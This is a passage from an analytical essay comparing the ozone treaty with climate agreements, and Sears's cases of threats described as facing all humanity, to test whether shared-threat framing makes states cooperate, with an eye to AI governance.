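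Scientists had not yet established what caused the hole, but a detailed 1986 assessment by NASA, the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) and others concluded that continued growth in CFCs would destroy a large amount of ozone. Sunstein also lists NASA's Ozone Trends Panel, which identified CFCs as the main cause of the hole, among the sources of findings that led to Montreal. But the panel's findings appeared in 1988, after governments had signed the treaty, so they can help explain only how governments later tightened it.

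In 1986 DuPont changed its position and supported an international freeze on CFC emissions as a precaution, though it still denied that CFCs were an imminent hazard. The company and other producers later pledged to stop making CFCs. Sunstein says the shift apparently followed significant progress on safe substitutes, though the companies' exact motives remain unclear. CFCs were not very profitable, and the producers probably worried about their reputations. American companies could also expect to do better than foreign ones in a market for substitutes. DuPont warned that participation had to be as broad as possible, or production would move to countries outside the agreement. The European Community suspected that American producers had "secretly developed substitutes" and that this explained the US government's enthusiasm.

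The alarm of the 1970s had changed the companies' interests. Regulation had already taken away much of their American market for CFCs, which gave them a reason to look for alternatives and left them with less to lose from an international agreement. They also stood to gain if their European competitors faced similar rules. Fear of skin cancer may therefore have helped produce the treaty a decade later by changing what DuPont wanted, even though a more frightening description had failed to persuade the Europeans directly.

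Officials in Washington still disagreed about whether to go beyond a freeze. The EPA favoured deep cuts, but the White House budget office was sceptical. In 1987 the Senate voted 80 to 2 to ask Reagan to seek an immediate freeze, a prompt cut of at least half and the virtual elimination of the chemicals. The president's Council of Economic Advisers then found that the value of preventing deaths from skin cancer far outweighed the cost of controls, even by industry's estimate, and the sceptics lost.

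The final negotiations opened in Montreal in September 1987. The United States had proposed cutting CFCs by 95 percent, while the European Community, led by France, Italy and the United Kingdom, preferred a freeze. They settled on a 50 percent cut by 1998 and a freeze on halons, a related group of chemicals, from 1992.

In London in 1990 the parties agreed to end the production and use of several CFCs by 2000. By then the European Community supported elimination. ICI, the main British producer, had also changed its view and saw "the potential commercial opportunities" in substitutes, according to a history quoted by Sunstein. British policy had again moved in the same direction as ICI's interests.

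### What the United States expected to gain

When Reagan signed the American ratification in April 1988, he spoke of the "health and well-being of all peoples of the world". But the EPA had estimated the costs and benefits to the United States alone. The table shows these estimates, in billions of 1985 dollars, alongside the government's projections of ozone loss.

| | No controls | United States acts alone | Treaty |
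|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit to the United States | – | 1,373 | 3,575 |
| Cost to the United States | – | 21 | 21 |
| Net benefit | – | 1,352 | 3,554 |
| Ozone loss by 2050 | 15.7% | 10.4% | 1.9% |
| Ozone loss by 2100 | 50% | 49% | 1.2% |

Most of the expected benefit of cutting CFCs was to health. The EPA projected more than five million skin cancer deaths and more than 25 million cataract cases by 2165 if CFCs were not controlled. It projected that halving CFCs would reduce these to about 200,000 deaths and two million cases.

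By these estimates, the United States would have gained $1,352 billion by cutting CFCs even if no other country had followed, so this was not a prisoner's dilemma. Acting alone would have been worthwhile unless the estimated benefit was about 65 times too high. The United States also had little reason to cheat on a treaty, because cheating could have saved it at most $21 billion, while its own emissions would have gone on damaging the ozone layer that protected Americans.

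The United States wanted a treaty anyway because, acting alone, it could delay most of the damage to the ozone layer for a few decades at its own expense, but could not prevent it. By 2050, American action alone would prevent 5.3 percentage points of ozone loss, more than a third of the 13.8 points that the treaty would prevent. By 2100, it would prevent only 1 point, against 48.8 for the treaty, because other countries would be releasing far more of the chemicals.

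These estimates depend on uncertain assumptions about the distant future. Sunstein also gives figures based on a 1997 Canadian study, in which the treaty prevents 333,500 skin cancer deaths worldwide by 2060. The EPA's figure of five million covers only Americans, but over a period more than a century longer. The EPA also discounted future benefits at a relatively low rate, which made deaths in the 22nd century count for more. As Sunstein points out, this may show some altruism towards future generations of Americans.

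The Competitive Enterprise Institute (CEI), a free-market campaign group, rejects the favourable accounting. Its *Doomsday Déjà vu*, written more than ten years after the treaty, argued that ozone depletion had proved far less serious than first stated and that the controls were costly. Whether or not CEI was right about the size of the danger, governments in the late 1980s believed that controls were well worth their cost. According to Sunstein, no systematic analysis at the time suggested that the treaty was against the American interest.

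### Did the calculation decide it?

Sunstein argues that American decisions drove the treaty's success, and that the United States based those decisions on an assessment of domestic costs and benefits. Grundmann, a professor of science and technology studies, counters that cost-benefit analysis was not decisive and that Reagan's government resisted controls for a long time. He credits a coalition of atmospheric scientists, the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) and officials at the EPA, NASA, the State Department and the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration. American manufacturers helped because they wanted European competitors to face the same restrictions. European opposition to controls softened after the Greens first entered the German parliament, and the other Europeans outmanoeuvred Britain.

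Grundmann and Sunstein both rely on Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator. His book *Ozone Diplomacy* describes both the coalition and the economists' study, which he called a "major break". The order of events favours Grundmann on one point. The Senate's resolution urged Reagan to stand by the country's "original position", so the government had already taken an ambitious position before the economists settled the argument inside the administration. The study therefore seems to have protected from critics a position that someone else must have proposed. Edward Parson, another historian of the treaty cited by Sunstein, gives the most credit for the 50 percent cut to a group of activist American officials who held to an extreme demand for months.

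But Grundmann mainly disputes the role of formal analysis. In his account, the manufacturers were pursuing their interests, and he agrees that substitutes quickly became available and made the cuts easier than industry had claimed. If the economists had found that controls would cost more than they saved, the coalition would have had a much harder time against the budget office.

Other scholars give more weight to knowledge and language. The political scientist Peter Haas credited a network of experts who shared an understanding of the problem and worked to persuade their governments to accept it. Karen Litfin, in *Ozone Discourses*, put more emphasis on how advocates presented the science. Litfin argued that the ozone hole made arguments for precaution more persuasive, even though its cause was still unknown. This is probably the best case that the way the threat was described affected the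 negotiators themselves. However, the argument that persuaded them was that CFCs last for a century or more and that waiting would make the damage harder to reverse, which a government could accept while thinking only of its own citizens.

Interests explain the differences between countries better than any of these accounts. They explain why the United States asked in 1983 for controls it had already imposed on itself, why Britain resisted longest, and why ICI accepted controls once it could sell substitutes. They explain less well why anyone restricted spray cans in the 1970s, when there was little evidence and the companies were opposed. Public alarm better explains those restrictions, which also cost little.

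### Bringing in the rest of the world

More than sixty countries attended the meeting in Montreal, and 24 of them signed the protocol on 16 September 1987, together with the European Community. Popular accounts sometimes state that 198 countries signed it that year, but 198 is the current number of parties, including the European Union. *World Ozone Day 2026* (International Ozone Commission, 2026) correctly describes the treaty as "ultimately signed by every country in the world".

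A small group could make a useful start because a few countries and companies produced most of the chemicals. To take effect, the treaty needed 11 ratifications from parties that together accounted for at least two thirds of world consumption. The key actors also had similar reasons to join. Legal Planet's *Climate Change, Ozone Depletion, and the New York Times* (2019) explains that the main emitters and the likely victims were both rich countries at high latitudes. The producers were diversified companies that were already developing substitutes.

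Developing countries used few CFCs but wanted more refrigerators. India and China pointed out that countries with less than a quarter of the world's people had been responsible for over 90 percent of CFCs. Sunstein adds that ozone loss mainly raises the risk of skin cancer for people with light skin, so many developing countries had less to gain from the treaty. But if they stayed out, CFC production could move to them.

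The negotiators first offered developing countries a ten-year grace period, during which each could increase its use of CFCs to as much as 0.3 kilograms a person before it had to start cutting. In London in 1990 the parties added the Multilateral Fund, through which richer countries pay the extra cost of switching to other chemicals. China joined the treaty in 1991 and India in 1992. Scientists had been warning them of the danger for years, so the warnings are unlikely to explain why they joined when they did. The offer of money is a better explanation, although the treaty's trade rules probably helped.

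The treaty's trade rules barred members from buying CFCs from countries outside the treaty and, later, from selling to them. A country that stayed out would lose access to most of the world market. Members had a strong reason to enforce the ban, because it also protected their own companies from competitors that faced no limits.

Side payments remain important and contested. In November 2026 the parties agreed on $695 million for the fund for 2027 to 2029, including $335 million carried over from earlier years. An expert panel had estimated the need at $1.28 billion to $1.75 billion, according to Refindustry's *ABRAVA tracks Montreal Protocol talks affecting Brazil’s HVACR sector* (2026).

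Each party must also report its production, imports and exports of the controlled chemicals every year. If a party falls short, another party, the secretariat or the party itself can refer the case to a ten-member Implementation Committee, which usually works out a plan for returning to compliance. The parties as a whole can then offer help, issue a warning or suspend the country's privileges under the treaty. When Russia announced in 1995 that it would miss the deadline for ending CFC production, the other parties arranged assistance and restricted its exports. In 2025, a disagreement over who should represent Eastern European states on the committee held up the parties' annual meeting, the research institute IISD reported.

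### A secret source of CFC-11

The reporting system can fail when a government leaves something out or doesn't know what its own factories are doing. The most serious known case involved CFC-11, which manufacturers once used to make insulating foam. The treaty required all countries to stop producing it by 2010, and governments had reported almost no production since 2006.

In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported in *Nature* that atmospheric CFC-11 had been falling only about half as fast since 2012 as in the decade before. They calculated that emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, give or take 5,000, an increase of 25 percent. The gap between concentrations in the northern and southern hemispheres had also widened, which pointed to a source in the north. Old foam and refrigerators still leak CFC-11, but they did not seem to account for the rise, so somebody was probably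 making the chemical in secret.

In 2019, Matthew Rigby and colleagues traced much of the rise in CFC-11 emissions to eastern China. They used atmospheric models to work out where pollution measured at Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan had come from. Eastern China's emissions were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014 to 2017 than in 2008 to 2012. The increase came mainly from around Shandong and Hebei provinces and accounted for at least 40 to 60 percent of the global rise. The researchers could not attribute the rest because too few stations were close enough to other possible sources. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had meanwhile found Chinese foam makers who admitted using CFC-11.

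Emissions then fell quickly. Montzka and colleagues reported in 2021 that the global total had dropped by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, to around 52,000 tonnes, close to its average before the rise. In a companion paper, Sunyoung Park and colleagues found that emissions from eastern China had fallen to about 5,000 tonnes in 2019, some 10,000 tonnes less than in 2014 to 2017. They thought prompt reporting, followed by action by Chinese industry and government, might have prevented a substantial delay in the ozone layer's recovery.

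Verification worked in this case, though official reports had missed the breach, because CFC-11 escapes into air that other countries can sample. The scientists did not need China's permission or access to its factories. Verification was also slow, with about five years passing between the start of the rise and the first paper. The parties could tolerate that delay because ozone loss builds up over decades, but it would matter far more for a technology that changes as quickly as AI.

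A similar problem has persisted for longer with HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas that factories produce as a by-product of making a refrigerant. The parties brought HFCs under the treaty in 2016 because they warm the climate, although they do not destroy ozone. Reported emissions of HFC-23 fell sharply around 2014, but atmospheric measurements showed no such fall. The environmental group NRDC cites studies suggesting that eastern and northern China could account for 20 to 50 percent of the gap. In November 2026 the parties responded by encouraging countries to share data voluntarily and requesting more analysis. They could not agree on arrangements for new monitoring stations or on measures against illegal trade, according to the Ozone Secretariat. *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (Arete News, 2026) reported a warning from WMO that the ability to track long-term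 recovery is disappearing.

### The ozone layer in 2026

Governments began cutting CFCs before the treaty required it, and many cut more than it required, so the treaty did not cause the whole reduction. Some countries would have made cuts without it. Others may have cut early because they expected the treaty, and Sunstein thinks it is unclear how much of the reduction to attribute to it.

Scientists prepare official assessments of ozone depletion for WMO and UNEP every four years. The executive summary of the latest, NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026), has been published, and the full report is due at the end of the year. According to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, scientists projected in the previous assessment, from 2022, that if policies stayed the same, ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the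 Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere.

An exemption in the treaty may delay the ozone layer's recovery. Companies can still use ozone-depleting chemicals as raw materials for other products, because the negotiators assumed that only 0.5 percent would escape. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) found in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* that industrial emissions are slowing the recovery. Together with spacecraft debris, these emissions could delay it by up to a decade, according to Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026).

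The size of the hole in any one year is weak evidence of this trend. The 2025 hole was small, but the 2026 hole was the seventh largest since satellite measurements began in 1979. The Ozone Secretariat attributes the 2026 hole's size mainly to an unusually strong ring of cold winds around Antarctica. It also notes that ozone concentrations inside the hole were still higher than in the worst years of the early 2000s.

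## Climate change: the same language, a weaker result

Within a year of the Montreal Protocol, scientists and governments were describing climate change as a danger to all humanity, often in more dramatic terms than they had used about ozone. If describing a shared threat were enough to make states cooperate, they should have had similar success with greenhouse gases. They have held annual talks, signed treaties and made promises, but global emissions are far higher than when the talks began.

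### Warnings from the top

In June 1988 more than 300 scientists and officials met in Toronto at the invitation of the Canadian government. In their closing statement, they warned that changes to the atmosphere could have consequences "second only to a global nuclear war" and urged governments to cut carbon dioxide emissions by 20 percent by 2005. Six months later the UN General Assembly declared climate change a "common concern of mankind" and asked for a global response. The first climate treaty came more than three years after these warnings, so the warnings preceded cooperation, as the claim about AI requires.

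Britain brought climate change to the UN Security Council in 2007. In 2021 twelve of the fifteen members voted to make it a regular part of the council's work on preventing conflict, but Russia vetoed the resolution. By August 2022, 18 national governments had declared a "climate emergency", according to the student essay *A Well-Intentioned Curse*. That November the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, told the annual climate conference that humanity had to "cooperate or perish". In a non-binding opinion in July 2025, the International Court of Justice called climate change an "urgent and existential threat" and advised unanimously that states have legal duties to protect the climate.

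Few dangers have been called a shared threat as often, or by as many official bodies, as climate change. Nathan Sears included it among his cases of macrosecuritization.

### What governments agreed

In the 1992 Framework Convention on Climate Change, governments agreed to prevent "dangerous" interference with the climate, share information and meet every year. The United States was the first industrialised country to ratify the convention, but it had strongly resisted binding limits on emissions and the text contained none, as Sunstein recounts. The 1997 Kyoto Protocol added binding limits, with richer countries promising to cut their combined emissions to about 5 percent below the 1990 level by 2008–2012, including a 7 percent cut for the United States. Developing countries promised no cuts, and the treaty had no trade penalties like those in the ozone agreement.

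Five months before Kyoto, the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against any climate treaty that would seriously harm the American economy or that set emissions limits for developed countries but not for developing countries over the same period. President Clinton's government signed the protocol in 1998 but never sent it to the Senate. President George W. Bush rejected it in 2001.

In 2007 Sunstein expected most members of the European Union to miss their Kyoto targets. By 2003 Spain's emissions had risen by 42 percent, though its target allowed only 15, and Canada's had risen by 24 percent, though it had promised a 6 percent cut. But Igor Shishlov and colleagues calculated in 2016 that all 36 countries that took full part had complied, nine of them by buying credits from others. That count excludes the United States, which never joined, and Canada, which withdrew. Some states could also keep their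 promises without changing anything. Russia, for example, had accepted a target equal to its 1990 emissions when economic collapse had already reduced them to 70 percent of that level.

At Copenhagen in 2009, leaders failed to agree on a binding successor to the Kyoto Protocol. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, nearly every country pledges to limit its emissions, but each sets its own target and faces no penalty for missing it. The United States left the agreement in 2020 under President Trump, rejoined in 2021 under President Biden, and left again in January 2026.

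Global greenhouse gas emissions were 58.4 billion tonnes in 2025, about the same as in 2024, according to the UNEP summary in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026). Over the past decade, 63 countries cut their emissions by a combined 1.8 billion tonnes, while 124 countries raised theirs by 7.2 billion. The newest national pledges would bring emissions 11 to 15 percent below the 2025 level by 2035. UNEP's scenarios require a 24 percent cut by then to stay below 2°C and a 45 percent cut to return to 1.5°C by 2100. UNEP expects 2.8°C of warming by 2100 under current policies. The pledges would lower that only to 2.6°C, according to Al-Monitor's *World falling 'dangerously short' on climate action* (2026).

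The November 2026 climate conference in Antalya, Turkey, was the longest in the history of the talks and ended without its main political agreement. Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) explains that the EU, Britain and several vulnerable countries rejected the proposed "Antalya pact", which had no clear references to curbing fossil fuels. Governments agreed on 36 other items, according to the presidency's count in Hürriyet Daily News' *COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock*. Around 80 countries also endorsed a target for using more electricity, outside the formal negotiations.

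### Has Paris made a difference?

Defenders of the Paris Agreement reply that the world would be heading for more warming without it. *By the end of the century, the planet will be 2.8°C warmer* (Balkan Green Energy News, 2025) reports that UNEP credits the agreement with a key role in lowering projected temperatures. Emissions grew by 1.7 percent a year between 1990 and about 2015, and by 0.8 percent a year after that. If the earlier rate had continued, emissions would have been about 63 billion tonnes in 2025, roughly 5 billion more than they were.

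Paris probably caused only part of that difference, because solar and wind power also became much cheaper. But earlier concern about the climate had helped to lower those prices. Germany began to guarantee high prices for solar power in 2000, and Chinese factories later expanded to meet the demand. Similarly, American alarm about spray cans gave DuPont a reason to look for substitutes for CFCs. In both cases, fear in one country helped to create cheaper alternatives that other countries could then adopt for their own reasons.

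Progress has since slowed. UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* estimates warming under current policies at 2.8°C, down from 3.1°C a year earlier, but 0.1°C of that drop came from a change of method, and UNEP expected the American withdrawal to cancel another 0.1°C. Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026) puts warming under current policies at 2.7°C, slightly above the projections the group made from 2021 to 2024, and describes climate action as essentially stalled for five years.

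### What Kyoto offered the United States

Sunstein explains the American refusal with estimates by the economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer. They estimated that under Kyoto the United States would have paid $325 billion and gained $12 billion in avoided damage, in 1990 dollars. Making the same cuts alone would have cost just as much and brought no measurable benefit. By contrast, the government had estimated the benefits of the ozone treaty at about 170 times its cost.

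Kyoto's estimated cost to the United States ranged from $91 billion, if American companies could buy emission permits from anywhere in the world, to $852 billion, if they could buy none from abroad. Even the lowest figure was more than seven times the benefit. The benefit was small because the treaty set no limits for China or India and only modest ones for the countries it covered. Nordhaus and Boyer calculated that it would lower the temperature in 2100 by 0.03°C and that the world as a whole would lose at least $119 billion.

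If these estimates were right, the United States would have been worse off under the Kyoto treaty even if every other party had kept its promise, so it did not face a prisoner's dilemma.

Officials who worked on the policy doubt that any such calculation decided it. Daniel Magraw, who worked in government from 1992 to 2001, wrote in *The Worst of Times, or "It Wouldn't Be Cool"* (2008) that no commonly accepted analysis played a strong role. He blamed a Congress hostile to regulation, the Bush administration's ties to the oil industry, and powerful supporters of coal. When one of his staff asked Bush why he would not sign the protocol, the president answered, "It wouldn't be cool." Magraw also noted that the Senate never had the chance to vote on Kyoto, although it is commonly believed to have rejected it.

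Jeffrey Frankel, a former economic adviser to Clinton, agrees that the uncertainties made a full cost-benefit analysis less useful than it might seem. But *You're Getting Warmer* (Frankel 2002) also shows how closely the negotiators watched the cost. They accepted a deeper cut at Kyoto than Clinton had proposed because they could spread it over six gases, which they estimated made it almost as cheap as his original offer. Frankel's account supports Sunstein's claim, which is only that politicians had a rough sense of what the treaty would cost and achieve.

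The figures also have a weakness that matters for shared-threat framing. Orszag and Dinan, in *Comment on Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2008), point out that Nordhaus and Boyer converted the uncertain possibility of an enormous loss into a much smaller but certain one, such as a 2 percent chance of losing 25 percent of income into a certain loss of half a percent. A leader who believed warnings of a threat to humanity might give that chance far more weight, so the estimates may describe the interests of leaders who did not believe them.

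Even so, Kyoto would hardly have reduced the chance of a catastrophe, so fear of one was a poor reason to join it, though a reason to want a much stronger treaty. The American negotiators did want developing countries to accept limits, but they proposed weaker targets for rich countries than Europe or Japan did.

### Conflict between states

Orszag and Dinan, who worked at the Congressional Budget Office, compiled figures for the five emitters that any serious agreement would have to include.

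| Emitter | Share of world emissions in 2000 | Expected damage from 2.5°C of warming, as a share of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 20.6% | 0.45% |
| China | 14.7% | 0.22% |
| European Union | 14.0% | 2.83% (European members of the OECD) |
| Russia | 5.7% | −0.65% (a gain) |
| India | 5.6% | 4.93% |

These estimates are old and also understate the risk of catastrophe, but they show what analysts expected at the time. The two largest emitters expected little damage, and Russia expected to benefit. India expected the most harm but had little to spend on preventing it, with an average income of only $820 a person.

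Side payments could bring reluctant countries into a climate agreement, as they did for ozone, but the sums would be much larger. Orszag and Dinan consider a plan to give China enough emission permits to cover its expected growth, so that it could sell any it did not use. This would make the deal better for China but worse for the United States, because other countries would have to accept fewer permits.

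Governments are still having the same argument. At COP31 in Antalya, they could not decide on a proposed target of $120 billion to help countries adapt to climate change, more than 170 times what the ozone fund will receive for 2027 to 2029. Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, report that many developing countries were willing to accept the pact, though they thought it weak on finance and objected to the EU's carbon charge on imports. They blame the EU for insisting on a promise to move away from fossil fuels. The European Parliament's *COP31 climate change conference* (2026) gives a different account, in which a small group blocked any language on fossil fuels and a majority refused a text without it. Everyone involved had endorsed the description of climate change as a common danger, but they disagreed about who should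 pay and whose industries should shrink.

### The United States and Britain change places

The United States had pressed for a treaty on ozone while Britain resisted, but on climate change Britain was among the strongest supporters of limits and the United States was the main obstacle. This reversal is Sunstein's strongest evidence, because governments described both dangers as global. A country's general respect for science or concern for humanity cannot explain why it led on one problem and resisted on the other. American party politics doesn't explain it either. Reagan, a Republican, signed the ozone treaty, and no Senate Democrat voted against the 1997 resolution opposing a treaty like Kyoto.

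National interests fit the pattern better. The United States had already given up most CFC aerosols, but its economy depended heavily on cheap coal and oil. British power companies were replacing coal with natural gas for commercial reasons, and by 1997 Britain's emissions were 5 percent below their 1990 level. Germany's were 10 percent below their 1990 level because much of East German industry had closed after reunification. Sunstein concludes that Britain and Germany promised little beyond what had already happened.

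He exaggerates here by measuring Germany and Britain against the EU's overall target of 8 percent. His own table shows that when EU members divided up that target, Germany promised a cut of 21 percent and Britain one of 12.5 percent, both well beyond what they had already achieved. Europe expected more damage from warming than the United States did, which may partly explain these promises, but public concern and a wish to look responsible probably mattered too.

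The timing weakens the British half of the comparison. By 1990 Britain had also changed its position on ozone and supported ending CFCs. It may have become more willing to protect the environment around then, whatever the balance of costs on each issue. The American half is more convincing because the United States held both positions at the same time. In the 1990s the Senate voted unanimously to end CFCs sooner than the treaty required, and later voted unanimously against the kind of climate treaty that other countries wanted.

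Another possibility is that Americans never accepted that climate change was as serious as ozone loss. In a 2006 poll, they ranked it ninth among environmental problems, well below damage to the ozone layer. Many had only a vague idea of either. In a 1993 survey, 59 percent thought it definitely or probably true that a hole in the earth's atmosphere caused the greenhouse effect. If so, the warnings failed to convince the public, and the American refusal is little evidence of how a convinced country would behave. But belief at the top of government was not enough. Frankel describes Vice President Al Gore as more knowledgeable and concerned about the environment than any other leading American politician in history. Yet Gore conceded that the administration would not submit Kyoto to the Senate without "meaningful participation" by developing countries.

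### Conflict within states

Most economists explain weak climate agreements by free-riding, in which each country leaves emissions cuts to others because it benefits from them anyway. Frankel takes this view. The political scientists Michaël Aklin and Matto Mildenberger challenged it in *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma* (2020). They argued that governments adopt climate policies regardless of what other countries do and whether a treaty restrains free-riders. They saw the main obstacle as conflict within each country between groups that would lose from climate policy and groups that would gain.

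Those who lose from limits on carbon are often easy to identify and well organised. Senator Robert Byrd, who co-sponsored the 1997 resolution, represented West Virginia, where coal mining was a major industry. DuPont could sell the chemicals that replaced CFCs, but a coal company cannot easily switch to selling wind power. The gains from a stable climate are spread over everyone, including people who are not yet born and so cannot vote for limits.

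Ordinary voters also disliked the most direct remedy, a tax on energy. Clinton had proposed one in his first year but failed to get it through Congress, and his advisers ruled out another attempt. In an August 1997 poll, only 48 percent of Americans supported adding 10 cents a gallon to the petrol tax. In a November poll, 60 percent said they would pay 25 cents more a gallon if it significantly reduced global warming. The second question mentioned the danger and left out the word "tax". Describing the purpose may therefore have increased support, but different pollsters asked the two questions, and politicians would eventually have had to use the word "tax".

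Several events fit Aklin and Mildenberger's argument. When the United States rejected Kyoto, nearly all the other rich countries ratified it anyway. In 2006 California independently adopted limits roughly like Kyoto's, though it could not expect to affect the climate much. If the fear of free-riders had decided policy, these countries and California would have waited for others to act.

But this evidence does not rule out free-riding, because a government in a prisoner's dilemma would also ignore what others do. Ratifying Kyoto also demanded little of many countries, because their targets were easy. Aklin and Mildenberger acknowledge that the two explanations often predict the same behaviour. In the Senate's resolution, for example, senators objected both to free-riding by developing countries and to the loss of American jobs, and nobody can tell which objection mattered more to them.

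What shared-threat framing could achieve depends on the main obstacle to cooperation. If it is free-riding, a frightened leader wants an agreement and needs to know that other states will keep it. If it is domestic opposition, the leader has to defeat or compensate the industries that would lose, even if every foreign government is trustworthy.

### Ozone and climate compared

| | Ozone | Climate |
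|---|---|---|
| Distribution | The United States expected health benefits far above its costs, and the main producers could profit from substitutes | The largest emitters expected little damage, and coal and oil producers would lose their main business |
| Verification | Governments report every year, and air samples can reveal secret production | Fuel records make energy emissions fairly measurable, but emissions from forests and farms are harder to measure |
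| Key actors | A few countries and companies made most of the chemicals | Five emitters produced about 60 percent of emissions in 2000, but nearly every business and household burns fossil fuel |
| Substitutes | Companies were close to having affordable ones when governments signed the treaty | Most were expensive in 1997, and some uses of fossil fuel still have no cheap alternative |

Problems with verification do not fully explain the weaker result on climate. UNEP's estimate of global emissions has a margin of error of about 9 percent, too wide to show whether they rose or fell between 2024 and 2025. But countries keep detailed records of the fuel they produce, trade and tax, which makes it difficult to hide a large part of their emissions. The United States openly refused to ratify Kyoto, and Canada openly left it. Verification would matter more under a stricter treaty, especially one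 with a world market in emissions permits. Orszag and Dinan warn that poor monitoring in one country could undermine the whole permit system.

The number of key states also differs less than one might expect, since an agreement among five emitters would have covered most of the problem. A bigger difference is that cutting emissions would require more people and companies to change what they do. Agreement is also harder because climate conferences decide by consensus, so a few countries can block a text that most others support, whereas the parties to the ozone treaty can tighten its existing limits by a vote.

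Comparing two cases that differ in so many ways cannot isolate one cause. The differences also depend on each other, because a cheap substitute reduces the losses from an agreement and so makes them easier to share. Magraw objects that Sunstein understates how far the problems differ. Scientists were much less certain about how the climate would change than about ozone, and the activities that cause warming are far more varied. Both differences give politicians reasons or excuses to delay. Sunstein warns that he has "only two data points" and concedes that neither treaty shows what the United States would do if its interests conflicted with the world's, because by the estimates he uses, Montreal was good for both the country and the world and Kyoto was bad for both.

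However, the comparison counts heavily against the strong version of the claim about AI, that seeing a common threat is enough to make states cooperate. One clear failure can refute a claim that something is sufficient, even if nobody knows exactly why it failed. A defender could answer that leaders used the language without believing it. Belief could then still matter, but decades of official warnings would have failed to produce it. In 2008 Magraw hoped that the threat to civilisation would make countries see that their survival depended on one another, much as the Second World War had changed their view of aggressive war, but the United States has since left the Paris Agreement twice.

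### Emergency and security language in national policy

The language could still have a weaker effect. Declarations of a climate emergency have precise dates, so it is possible to check what governments did soon afterwards. Britain's Parliament declared an emergency on 1 May 2019, and by the end of June the government had put a target of net-zero emissions by 2050 into law. But ministers had asked their advisers about such a target the previous October, so at most the declaration, and the protests that led up to it, helped a plan that was already under way. Canada's House of Commons declared an emergency on 17 June 2019, and the government approved the expansion of an oil pipeline the next day.

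*A Well-Intentioned Curse* argues that security language did harm by encouraging governments to treat the climate as a matter of national interest and protect themselves first. It cites research on fisheries, and on rivers shared by China and India, in which states cooperated less after they began to treat a resource as a security matter. This argument fits the climate record poorly, because governments were already bargaining over their national interests at Kyoto, ten years before the Security Council first discussed climate change.

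Europe's response to Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 is a better example of climate policy changing alongside security language, but the danger was Russia rather than a threat to humanity. European leaders described dependence on Russian gas as a risk to their own security. The European Commission proposed raising the EU's 2030 target for renewable energy from 40 to 45 percent, and the EU settled on 42.5 percent. Gas had also become extremely expensive, so Europe's material interests changed at the same time as its language. Twenty years earlier, Frankel had suggested that Americans might accept more expensive energy only if it also served other aims, such as relying less on oil for national security.

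## Other dangers described as threats to humanity

Advanced AI might give one great power a military advantage over another. In that respect, it is more like nuclear and biological weapons than like refrigerator chemicals or coal smoke. Nathan Sears included both kinds of weapons in his doctoral thesis, which compares ten attempts to persuade great powers that a danger threatened all of humanity. He defended it at the University of Toronto in October 2022 (Lecavalier and Stiles, 2023).

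### Sears's ten cases

In each case, people with some authority on the subject, such as atomic scientists or climatologists, described a danger as a threat to humanity's existence and called for extraordinary action. Sears counted the attempt as a failure if it did not lead to a response by states "sufficient to reduce or neutralize the danger". He studied three cases in detail (atomic energy from 1942 to 1946, biological weapons from 1968 to 1972, and AI from 2014) and the others more briefly. The table shows his verdicts and the highest degree of cooperation governments reached.

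| Case | Sears's verdict | Highest degree of cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| International control of atomic energy | Failure | Regular talks in a UN commission from 1946 |
| Nuclear proliferation | Success | Verified limit, under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 |
| Biological weapons | Success | Specific commitment, under a 1972 convention without inspections |
| Ozone hole | Success | Measured change in behaviour |
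| Nuclear winter | Success | Measured change in behaviour, if fear of nuclear winter caused the arms cuts that began in 1987 |
| Global warming | Failure | Specific commitment, under the Kyoto Protocol |
| Prohibition of nuclear weapons | Failure | Specific commitment, under a 2017 treaty that no nuclear-armed state has joined |
| AI (up to 2022) | Failure | Joint statement of principles by the G20 in 2019 |
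| Climate emergency | Failure | Specific commitment, through national pledges under the Paris Agreement |
| Biodiversity loss | Failure | Specific commitment, through targets for 2020 that the world missed |

Sears explained these results by a contest between two ways of describing a danger, as a threat shared by all humanity or as a matter of national security. When the national-security description prevails among the great powers, they fail to agree on the common threat and put their own power first. According to the thesis abstract in *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, which description prevails depends on how stable the distribution of power between states is, how strong the competing domestic groups are and what they want, and what leaders believe about the threat.

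Only the last of these concerns belief, while the other two concern power and interests. Power and interests could produce both the framing and the failure. If a rival is catching up, for example, leaders may talk more about national security and also become less willing to accept limits. The talk and the failure would then occur together even if the talk had no effect.

The verdicts are also open to question. *Nathan Sears* (Belfield, 2023), a tribute by a colleague at Cambridge, describes the puzzle as why the great powers agreed that some issues, but not others, were existential threats requiring extraordinary action. If success means that the great powers agreed, the finding that success depends on great-power agreement is unsurprising. If it means that the danger fell, some of the successes look doubtful. The ten cases also provide less evidence than ten independent cases would, because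 four concern nuclear weapons and two concern the climate.

### The Baruch Plan

Few officials have described a shared threat in stronger terms than Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to the UN Atomic Energy Commission. In June 1946 he told its members they were there "to make a choice between the quick and the dead". Atomic bombs had destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki ten months earlier, so the danger was not hypothetical. The Soviet Union had already supported setting up the commission, which was to plan the elimination of atomic weapons.

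*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. In one of them, Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe describe the years after the Second World War as a rare time when great powers seriously discussed avoiding an arms race. Between 1944 and 1951, influential people considered proposals that would normally have seemed naive, including giving up the American monopoly on the atomic bomb.

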